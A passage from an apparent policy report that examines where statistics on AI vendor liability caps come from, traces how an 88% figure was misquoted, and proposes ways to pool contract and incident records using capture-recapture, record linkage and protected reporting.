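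Common Paper gives away standard contracts and runs a service for negotiating and signing them. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers contracts that companies signed, which is an advantage over posted forms. But everyone in the sample chose to start from Common Paper's templates. In 96% of the sample's software-service agreements, the liability cap equals the fees paid. That may reflect what companies want, or only that few people change a template.

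| Source | Contracts | Share with a liability cap | Number of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Evolution | Vendors' standard forms | Almost 97% | 880 |
| Legal Evolution | Customers' standard forms | About 47% | 117 |
| Legal Evolution | Negotiated contracts | Almost 93% | 289 |
| Mack, with TermScout data | AI vendors' contracts | 88% | Not given |
| Mack, with TermScout data | Software services generally | 81% | Not given |
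| Common Paper | Signed software-service agreements | 99% (as a multiple of fees) | Not given separately |

Common Paper reports 16,140 agreements from 2,223 companies, but that total includes non-disclosure agreements and contracts with early testers, so the 96% figure must be based on fewer agreements.

A change in a contract template can also look like a change in the market. The share of agreements with unlimited liability for some claims, such as fraud or gross negligence, rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year. Customers may have bargained harder, or the increase may reflect the new version of its standard agreement that Common Paper released in 2025. The report doesn't separate the two explanations.

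The findings on AI are harder to attribute to the template alone. About 20% of the software-service agreements now contain a negotiated change to the AI terms, up from under 4% in 2024. The share of agreements that forbid the vendor to train AI on the customer's data rose from less than 1% to 14%. Common Paper also noticed vendors adding language that makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs, though it doesn't report how often.

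### What the Stanford post reports

The most widely repeated figures on AI contracts come from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a March 2025 post by Mack on the website of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. Mack uses TermScout's data to compare AI vendors with software services generally. She reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, against 81% of software services, and that 33% of AI vendors offer an indemnity for third parties' intellectual-property claims. A parallel article, *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (Mack, 2025), reports that 58% of software services offer that indemnity.

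The 81% figure is puzzling because Legal Evolution, also using TermScout's data, had found caps in almost 97% of vendors' forms. The two analyses may have used different contracts or defined a cap differently. If 97% is the baseline, AI vendors would look less likely than other vendors to cap their liability.

Mack thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of technology contracts but doesn't say how many came from AI vendors. Her percentages suggest that it may have been 24. The six figures for AI vendors' contracts are 88%, 38%, 33%, 92%, 17% and 17%, which match 21, 9, 8, 22, 4 and 4 contracts out of 24 after rounding. No smaller sample fits all six. Much larger samples would also fit, so this doesn't prove that she had 24 contracts. But only about a quarter of whole-number percentages can come from a sample of 24, so all six would be unlikely to fit by chance.

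If there were only 24 contracts, the margin of error on the 88% would run from about 68% to 97%, even if they had been picked at random. The 88% would then be no evidence that AI vendors differ from software services, whose rate was 81%. The lower rate of indemnities would be more likely to reflect a real difference.

A small sample would also help explain why 17% appears for two different promises. One is a warranty that the product matches its documentation, which 42% of software-service contracts contain. The other is a commitment to comply with all applicable laws, which 36% contain. TermScout asks about the two separately, so both figures may be right, but "17%" is ambiguous unless the promise is named.

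### How 88% became one month's fees

The CodeX post states that AI vendors often cap liability at fixed amounts below industry norms, but it doesn't specify those amounts or give a typical size for the caps. A year later, the 88% figure was being cited as the share of vendors that cap liability at one month's fees.

The change appears to have begun with *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, a post of 15 September 2025 by two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker (Loring and Sevener, 2025). They cite "a recent study", which they don't name, for the 88% and then add that vendors are "often limiting damages to monthly subscription fees". They may have had other evidence for the addition, but later in the post they describe caps as often equal to annual fees or a modest multiple of them.

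Other writers then dropped the word "often". Brandon Sneider, who advises companies on AI, provides two examples:

| Date | Source | Claim attached to the 88% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Mack | Vendors cap their liability |
| September 2025 | Loring and Sevener | Vendors cap their liability, "often" at monthly fees |
| March 2026 | Sneider | Vendors cap their liability at one month's fees |

*The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* (Sneider, 2026) credits the monthly claim to Jones Walker. It keeps the word "often" in one passage but omits it from the summary and the table of key data. *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation* (Sneider, 2026) also credits an article on CIO.com. That article is probably not the claim's original source, since Brown & Brown's *Need to Strengthen AI Risk Protections in Vendor Contracts?* (2025) announced the article on 5 November, seven weeks after the Jones Walker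 post.

With a cap of one month's fees, the marketplace could recover at most $10,000, compared with $120,000 under a 12-month cap. A buyer who wrongly believes that nearly every AI vendor insists on the one-month cap might accept it, or might mistake an ordinary 12-month cap for a generous offer.

The available evidence suggests that vendors most often cap damages at 12 months' fees. In the Legal Evolution data, 51% of the vendors' forms with a cap set it at that amount, and only 3.5% of negotiated contracts, or about ten, had a lower cap. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that the major AI providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees, as Anthropic's standard terms do. Some smaller AI vendors may well use monthly caps, but nothing published supports a figure of 88%.

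### Why the error is hard to correct

A reader can check a claim about a court filing by reading the filing, but checking the 88% figure would require the list of AI vendors, the date of each contract and the recorded size of each cap. TermScout's questions cover cap size, so the company probably has that data and could correct the error by publishing one more number.

National Law Review republished the Jones Walker post as *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) on the day it appeared, and another legal site republished it two days later. If Loring and Sevener corrected the sentence now, those copies could still have the old wording.

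PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* attributes several of the figures to a "Stanford analysis", although the data came from TermScout, a private company. The CodeX post describes Mack as a CodeX affiliate, and TermScout's website now lists her as its chief executive. Her role doesn't make the numbers wrong, but readers who think they came from a university study may not ask about the sample.

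TermScout's *The NDA Was Never Designed for AI* (2026) reports that 38% of the large companies' non-disclosure agreements TermScout reviewed in early 2026 had an AI provision. A later heading stretches that figure to cover non-disclosure agreements in general. The page mentions "thousands" of contracts but does not give the number of large-company agreements reviewed.

Without access to the closed data, researchers could collect AI vendors' posted terms and count the liability caps themselves. This would give a better figure for standard terms, but it wouldn't show what TermScout counted or what customers negotiate in private.

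### Mergers, where terms and claims meet

Lawyers who negotiate company sales have had shared statistics for years. The American Bar Association publishes studies of the terms on which public companies buy private ones, such as how much of the price a seller may have to repay if its promises prove false. Volunteers read the agreements that buyers filed with the SEC. Anyone can look these up, so an error like the monthly-fee claim would be easier to catch. But the studies leave out deals too small for a public buyer to file.

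SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a deal closes, can fill part of that gap because it works on many unfiled deals and publishes pooled figures on their terms. It also handles the disputes that follow, so it has published separate figures on how often buyers make claims and how those claims end. An AI contract database like TermScout's has no comparable data on claims. It can record that the marketplace's cap was $120,000, but not that the agent failed or that the vendor paid.

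The closest counterpart for AI might be a law firm or insurance broker that helps many customers buy AI products and later handles their claims. Its clients would still have to agree to let it use their records, and its figures would cover only the kind of customer that hires such a firm.

### Banks' shared losses

In 2002 a group of banks set up ORX, an association that pools data on its members' losses from fraud, system failures, processing mistakes and similar causes. Members report every such loss above a threshold, traditionally €20,000, with its amount, dates, type and line of business. ORX removes the bank's identity and returns the combined data to members, while the public gets only summaries.

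ORX also collects members' income, which gives analysts a rough measure of exposure. Because members agree to report every loss above the threshold, the pool should depend less on publicity than a press-based database does. It still misses losses that a bank fails to notice.

Banks had a strong reason to join. Under the international capital rules known as Basel II, a bank that wanted to use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against these losses had to consider losses at other banks. No rule gives AI vendors a comparable reason to share data on their losses.

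A bank's loss from a faulty AI agent may already be in ORX's data. If an agent sent 200 payments to the wrong accounts, the bank would probably report a processing error. An analyst couldn't find the case later unless the form also recorded that AI was involved. Adding a field for AI involvement would be much easier than creating a new database, though it would cover only financial firms.

### What insurers know about AI losses

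US insurers have pooled claims data for even longer. They report premiums and losses in standard codes to statistical organizations, including ISO, now part of the data company Verisk. Because these organizations know how much coverage insurers sold and how much they paid in claims, they can calculate rates that incident databases can't, such as the average loss for a given type of policy.

The codes are a problem for AI. The marketplace might claim for its lost refunds under a cyber policy or under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Common Paper points out that it isn't obvious whether a wrong AI output is a professional error, a product defect or something existing policies don't clearly cover. Loring and Sevener make a similar point about discrimination claims over biased algorithms. If insurers file the same kind of failure under several headings, it is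 hard to work out its total cost from the pooled data.

No public, industry-wide count of AI claims or payouts appears to exist. More is public about what insurers refuse to cover. The law firm Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* describes insurers increasingly limiting or excluding AI losses in 2025 and 2026. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered insurers standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The wording is optional, so its existence doesn't show how many policies contain the exclusion.

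Exclusions could also slow the collection of data. An insurer that excludes AI losses will receive fewer claims for them, because customers who know about the exclusion have little reason to file. It will then have less evidence for pricing the risk and offering coverage again. Insurers that cover AI losses will learn more, but they can profit from withholding that knowledge from competitors. Even their claim files may not show the cause of a failure, since lawyers often withhold forensic reports from insurers.

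Contract databases have a related gap, because they record vendors' promises but not whether the vendors could pay. Honigman asks what an indemnity is worth without insurance behind it. Only 13% of the software-service agreements in Common Paper's sample require the vendor to carry any insurance, and about 7% require errors-and-omissions coverage. Some vendors will have coverage that their contracts don't mention, but their customers have no contractual right to it.

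### When the contract itself is confidential

TermScout's 2023 presentation *Contract AI Fundamentals* warned customers that contract data is confidential to the other party as well as to them. The warning applies to TermScout's own method. If a confidentiality clause covers the terms of the contract with the refund agent's vendor, the marketplace could breach it by uploading the document, even if the names are removed afterward. Many such clauses allow disclosure to lawyers and other advisers, but a benchmarking company may not count as an adviser.

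The simplest solution is a clause that lets either side send the contract to a named pool that publishes only combined figures. A large customer or a government agency buying AI could ask for this. A law could also override the contract's secrecy clause for this purpose, as the Cures Act did for reports about health-record software.

Customers could contribute some old contracts without asking the vendor if they waited until the duty of confidentiality ended. In Common Paper's data, 79% of non-disclosure agreements set a fixed period of confidentiality, and in three-quarters of those the period is two years. Those agreements mostly cover early sales talks, and confidentiality duties in service contracts may last longer. The data would arrive late for a fast-changing product, but still in time for a study of who bears losses.

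### Competition law and deals too large to hide

Competitors also have to be careful about sharing contract terms. US courts can find an exchange of prices unlawful if it weakens competition, even if nobody agreed to fix prices. A liability cap is part of what a customer gets for its money, so vendors that learned each other's lowest acceptable cap might stop offering better ones.

Federal guidance once described a safe way to run such surveys in health care, and other industries followed it. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidance in 2023, so an AI pool could not rely on it. Insurers are in a better position because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts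 much of their business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it.

A pool that collects contracts from customers in many industries and publishes only broad averages would carry less risk than one run by the vendors. The old conditions would still make sense, but they would be hard to meet for frontier developers because one or two companies could easily account for more than a quarter of the contracts.

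The same concentration makes companies easy to identify. A database row with the price and notice period of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX would identify both companies even if it called them "developer" and "supplier". The pool could replace exact amounts with ranges or leave out any group with only a few members. Either method would remove detail about the largest contracts, where a failure might cost the most.

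Competitors have a reason to try to identify one another in an anonymized database. Chicken buyers who sued major US processors alleged that the processors could tell which rivals were behind the anonymous figures in reports from a company called Agri Stats. AI developers could attempt the same, because they know their own contracts and much about their rivals' customers.

### Who pays for the figures

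The companies that publish contract statistics usually sell something related to them. TermScout sells ratings and certification, including to vendors whose contracts it rates. Common Paper benefits when companies see its templates as the market standard. Law firms and consultants that quote alarming figures also sell help with negotiation. A commercial publisher has less reason than a researcher to draw attention to a small sample, though this doesn't show that its figures are false.

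Funding from a regulator or a group of universities would reduce the conflict, but an independent pool might struggle to obtain contracts that companies now upload in return for a useful service. Meanwhile, existing publishers could release the number of contracts behind each percentage and the exact question that coders answered. TermScout could also list every standard form in its sample, with its date and the size of its cap, without revealing secrets, because vendors have already posted these forms online.

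## Comparing and combining the two kinds of records

The online marketplace can learn from a contract database that its $120,000 liability cap is typical, but not how often refund agents fail. It could learn about a faulty update from protected incident reports, like those pilots send to NASA, but those reports would not show who would have to pay for the damage.

| | Protected incident reports | Anonymized contracts |
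|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | One failure or near miss | One contract |
| Who supplies it, and why | Staff, hospitals or companies, to avoid a penalty, warn others or obey a reporting law | Customers and vendors, in return for benchmarks or certification |
| Legal shield | A statute or rule limits use of the report against whoever made it | Usually only the database operator's promise of confidentiality |
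| Main bias | Misses failures that nobody noticed or wanted to admit | Overrepresents standard forms and the operator's own customers |
| Who can check it | The body that receives it, until it removes the names | The operator; outsiders can check only terms posted online |
| Question it answers | What failed, and why? | Who would have to pay? |

### Whether low caps go with more failures

If low liability caps make vendors less careful, deployments with lower caps should have more failures. To test this, a researcher would need to know the cap, the number of failures and the amount of use for each deployment. Incident reports usually leave out the cap, contract databases leave out the failures, and neither usually records the amount of use.

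Medical researchers have linked similar records. In 1991, Localio and colleagues matched about 30,000 New York hospital records to the state's malpractice claims. They needed both sources to find that, of the 280 patients whom reviewers judged to have been injured by negligence, only eight had filed a claim.

Linked AI records could still mislead if customers report failures at different rates. Suppose 100 customers have low caps and 100 have high caps, and all use their agents equally. The low-cap customers have 20 failures and the high-cap customers have 10. A customer who can recover little has less reason to file a claim, so suppose the low-cap customers report 30% of their failures and the high-cap customers report 80%. The linked file would then contain six failures under low caps and eight under high caps, which would make low caps look safer.

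Even with complete reporting, the caps might not be the cause. Vendors of riskier products may insist on lower caps, and a customer with enough bargaining power to win a high cap may also test its agents more carefully. A better test would follow one vendor's customers before and after the vendor changed its standard cap.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Suppose a regulator has records of 60 AI incidents from one year and a liability insurer has records of 40. Twelve incidents are on both lists, so together the lists contain 88 different incidents. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many incidents are on neither list.

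The regulator has 12 of the insurer's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all incidents, then its 60 records imply a total of about 200:

N = n₁n₂/m = (60 × 40)/12 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on the two lists, m is the number of matches and N is the estimated total. About 112 incidents would be on neither list.

This formula tends to give too high a total when there are few matches. The Chapman correction reduces that bias:

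N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 41)/13 − 1 ≈ 191

With only 12 matches, the estimate is still rough. Its 95% range runs from about 117 to 265, and even that range depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kinds of incident in the same place and period.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell which records match.
- An incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other.
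- On at least one list, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The lists also have to use the same unit of counting. For the hypothetical health insurer's 400 wrong denials, a regulator might have nine patient complaints while the liability insurer has one notice of loss.

Removing names can hide matches. If it hides six of the 12, the formula gives (60 × 40)/6 = 400 incidents, twice the estimate with all 12 matches. The Chapman correction would reduce this only to 356. False matches lower the estimate.

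Severe incidents can make the estimate too low, because they are more likely to reach both lists. In this variation, 200 incidents really happened and the lists are the same length as before:

| | Happened | Regulator's list | Insurer's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| Minor | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 | 160 |
| All, calculated together | 200 | 60 | 40 | 21 | 114 |

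Calculating the total from the combined lists misses 86 incidents. Estimating severe and minor incidents separately gives the right answer, but only if both lists grade severity the same way. The minor group also has so few matches that overlooking one would raise its estimate from 160 to 240.

No version of the formula can count failures that had no chance of reaching one of the lists. If a policy excludes AI losses, for example, the insurer may never hear of them. Wrong answers that nobody noticed also go uncounted.

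Governments use the method despite these problems. After a census, the US Census Bureau surveys a separate sample of homes and checks how many of their residents the census counted. Peru's truth commission compared several lists of people killed or missing in the 1980–2000 conflict. It had documented about 24,000 victims and estimated a total of about 69,000. The economist Silvio Rendón later reanalyzed the data and estimated about 48,000. By either estimate, the documented cases were far from complete, but the choice of method changed the estimated total by about 21,000.

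### Where the 91% for wildlife strikes comes from

Wei and Heim cite a 91% reporting rate for wildlife strikes (collisions between animals and aircraft). According to *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2014*, that rate covers only commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service, from 2009 to 2013. The estimate for all civil aircraft at those airports, including private planes, is 47%. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) still cites the 91% rate, although the data behind it is more than a decade old.

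The 1990–2014 report attributes its recent estimates to the biologist Richard Dolbeer but doesn't explain how he reached 91%. His earlier study, *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (2009), shows two ways to estimate a reporting rate.

The main one uses 27 airports as a benchmark. Dolbeer chose airports where a biologist oversaw a well-established wildlife program, and assumed that they reported every strike. Their rate was 29.23 strikes per 100,000 takeoffs and landings. He assumed that the true rate was the same at all other passenger airports. The average reported rate for all the airports, weighted by traffic, was 11.29. Dividing 11.29 by 29.23 gives 39%, his estimate of the share of strikes reported from 2004 to 2008. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) gives 42% for the same years, so Dolbeer may have revised the figure in his later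 study.

The airports probably did not all have the same true rate, because an airport with many birds has more reason to hire a biologist. The 27 airports also reported 3.6 times as many damaging strikes per movement as other airports in the same states. People are less likely to overlook a damaging strike, so part of the difference was probably real. In that case, the other airports missed fewer strikes than Dolbeer calculated, and more than 39% of strikes were reported.

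His second method is closer to capture-recapture. An engine manufacturer gave him a list of cases in which an airliner's engine had sucked in a bird, and he looked for them in the FAA's database. He found 128 of 299 cases (43%) from 1990 to 1994, and 247 of 297 (83%) from 2004 to 2008. The second result is close to the 79% that the FAA later published for commercial aircraft in those years.

However, people are probably more likely to report a bird that enters an engine than one that glances off a wing, so 83% may be too high for strikes in general. The lists also may not be independent, because staff add strikes from other sources to the FAA's database.

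The 91% is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for airliners but not for private planes. If Dolbeer used the benchmark method again to produce it, the estimate depends on the same doubtful assumption.

A regulator could create a similar benchmark for AI by finding a few companies that keep unusually complete logs and comparing their failures per million tasks with the rates other companies report. It would have to compare companies whose agents do similar work, or it might mistake the effect of harder tasks for better reporting.

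The strike data also shows why it helps to count severe incidents separately. Reported strikes on commercial aircraft doubled from about 4,000 in 2000 to 8,000 in 2015, but *The National Wildlife Strike Database* (Dolbeer, Begier and Weller, 2018) reports that damaging strikes near airports fell from 398 to 259 over the same period. Some news outlets concluded from the rise in reported strikes that the danger was growing. The average weight of the birds in the reports also fell, from 0.76 kg in 2000 to 0.27 kg in 2024. The FAA takes this as a sign that people now report more collisions with small birds, which rarely do damage.

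### Linking records without publishing names

Regulators and insurers could match AI records reliably by giving each incident a shared code before they remove any names. In the invented insurance case, the health insurer would request a random code when it discovered the wrong denials. It would put the code on its report to the regulator and its notice to the liability insurer, and the vendor would use the same code in its report. A second code, assigned when the health insurer bought the agent, would connect the failure to the contract.

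Without codes, staff would have to match records by date, industry and size of loss. Pustozerova and colleagues note that computers running parts of the same AI system can have inconsistent clocks, and that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Many legal claims arrive later than that, so the logs that could confirm a match may already be gone.

A trusted intermediary would hold only the list that matches codes to companies, and the analysts would hold the reports and contracts with the names removed. Anyone who stole one would still lack the other, though a detailed record might identify a company without the list. Replacing each name with a scrambled version would give weaker protection, because so few companies build frontier models that anyone who knew the scrambling formula could try every name.

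The records can be kept in different places. Wei and Heim describe a "federated" option in which governments, companies and nonprofits run their own systems under a common reporting standard. They also cite a US directory of dam failures that combines material from federal programs, engineers, professional organizations and private collections.

Linked records would often be too revealing to publish even without names, but researchers could study them in a secure facility. The US Census Bureau and its partners already run such facilities for confidential data on businesses and households. Approved researchers work there on government systems, and staff check their results before release. A researcher who recognized a company would face criminal penalties for naming it. However, approval can take months, and a journalist would probably not qualify.

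### How one deployment can identify a company

Suppose a database publishes this table of 75 incidents, along with the average amount vendors paid in each group:

| Customer's industry | Cap of one year's fees or less | Higher cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Banking | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Health insurance | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 45 | 30 | 75 |

If only one health insurer has publicly said that it negotiated a higher cap, competitors can guess that the single incident happened at that insurer. The "average" payment for that group is then the exact amount the insurer's vendor paid.

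The usual protection is a minimum cell size, which stops a database from publishing figures based on too few cases. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't let researchers publish counts of one to ten patients. Suppose the AI database sets its minimum at five incidents. If it hides only the 1, a reader can recover it by subtracting 11 from 12. If it also hides the 11, a reader can still recover the 1 from the "higher cap" column by calculating 30 − 14 − 15.

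The database therefore has to hide both figures for health insurance and both for banking. A reader can then work out only that the hidden number is between 0 and 12. But four of the six figures inside the table are now hidden, and the table no longer shows which kind of cap applied in 39 of the 75 incidents (52%). The database would also have to withhold the matching payment averages.

Combining banking and health insurance into one row would lose less information. The row would show 23 incidents under low caps and 16 under higher ones, so a researcher could still compare caps across all 75 incidents. But a health regulator would have to use the secure facility to learn anything specific about health insurers.

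The rule should set a minimum number of companies as well as a minimum number of incidents, because all 11 low-cap incidents in health insurance could have happened at one company.

### A combined design

A law could combine the two kinds of record by treating facts, analysis and contract data differently:

| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Can plaintiffs use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of facts, within days of discovery | Product and version, dates, what happened, number of people affected | The regulator and the people affected; the public after repairs, without victims' names | Yes |
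| Analysis of the cause | Who made which mistake, and what to fix | A neutral safety body | No |
| Contract form, at signing | Cap, exclusions, indemnities, required insurance | Researchers in a secure facility | No, but they can still seek the contract itself |
| Loss record, when claims close | What each company paid | Researchers in a secure facility | No, but existing rules apply to the payment records |
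| Use record, every quarter | Number of tasks completed | Researchers in a secure facility; the public sees totals | No, but they can still seek the logs |

The split between facts and analysis follows Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for computer breaches. The notice would be compulsory for incidents that caused serious harm or affected many people, while individual staff could report near misses voluntarily to the safety body. The law would override non-disclosure clauses for all these records and require companies to preserve logs and the exact version of the model until any claims were over. The safety body would have to publish warnings that name the faulty product.

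In the hypothetical insurance case, all 400 patients would learn that the agent had wrongly denied their claims. Other insurers would hear about the blank-field error within weeks. Researchers could later see that the failure cost $3 million and that the cap limited the vendor's share to $500,000. With enough similar records, they could begin to test whether low caps are associated with more failures.

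### Objections to the design

The patients could object that the law would keep the engineer's report from them, the same loss that plaintiffs would suffer under Schwarcz and colleagues' plan. Without the report, they might be able to prove from the notice, the logs and employees' testimony that the agent misread blank fields, but not that a manager had ignored a warning.

To limit this loss, the law should protect only analysis written after the failure. Earlier emails and tests, including any February test that predicted the March failure, would stay open to discovery, even if a lawyer had directed the testing. A judge could also lift the protection if a company filed false facts or destroyed its logs. Some patients would still be worse off, especially if outside experts couldn't reproduce the failure. But only nine patients complained in the original version of the case, so the other 391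 would probably gain more from the notice than they would lose without the report.

A company would worry more about the notice, because it tells hundreds of people that they may have a claim. That risk is real, and the law can't remove it without keeping injured people uninformed. Companies have a stronger objection to committing to facts within days, since early accounts are often wrong. The law could let them correct a notice for a limited time without a court treating the first version as an admission.

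Companies would also fear that a plaintiff could use the loss records to find out what other customers had received, or that a hacker could steal the records. Keeping the database's copies out of discovery would deal with the first problem. To reduce the risk of theft, analysts could link records only for an approved question and delete the linked file afterward.

Some companies might try to avoid filing notices by looking less hard for failures. The use records would provide a partial check. If a vendor's agents completed 50 million tasks with no reported incidents while similar vendors reported dozens, the regulator would have a reason to audit that vendor.

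A regulator might object that the safety body could become too close to the companies it studies, because it would depend on them for candid analyses and hire from the same small group of engineers. It might soften or delay its warnings, and outsiders couldn't tell because the analyses would be secret. Even without pressure from industry, a public body can decide that secrecy is more efficient, as the FDA did when it kept millions of device reports out of its public database.

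A fixed levy on vendors would make the body less dependent on any one company's goodwill than voluntary fees would. The body could also bar its analysts from working for the regulator or the industry while they work for it, as NASA does. It should publish how long each warning took and which vendors refused to make repairs. A separate panel should decide which researchers may use the secure facility, since the body might otherwise turn away its critics.

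These measures would also need an outside auditor who could read everything, including the analyses. The auditor could compare the body's files with insurers' loss records. If the body had reports on 70% of the serious failures in those records one year and 40% the next, the auditor could investigate whether companies had stopped reporting or the body had stopped recording what they sent.
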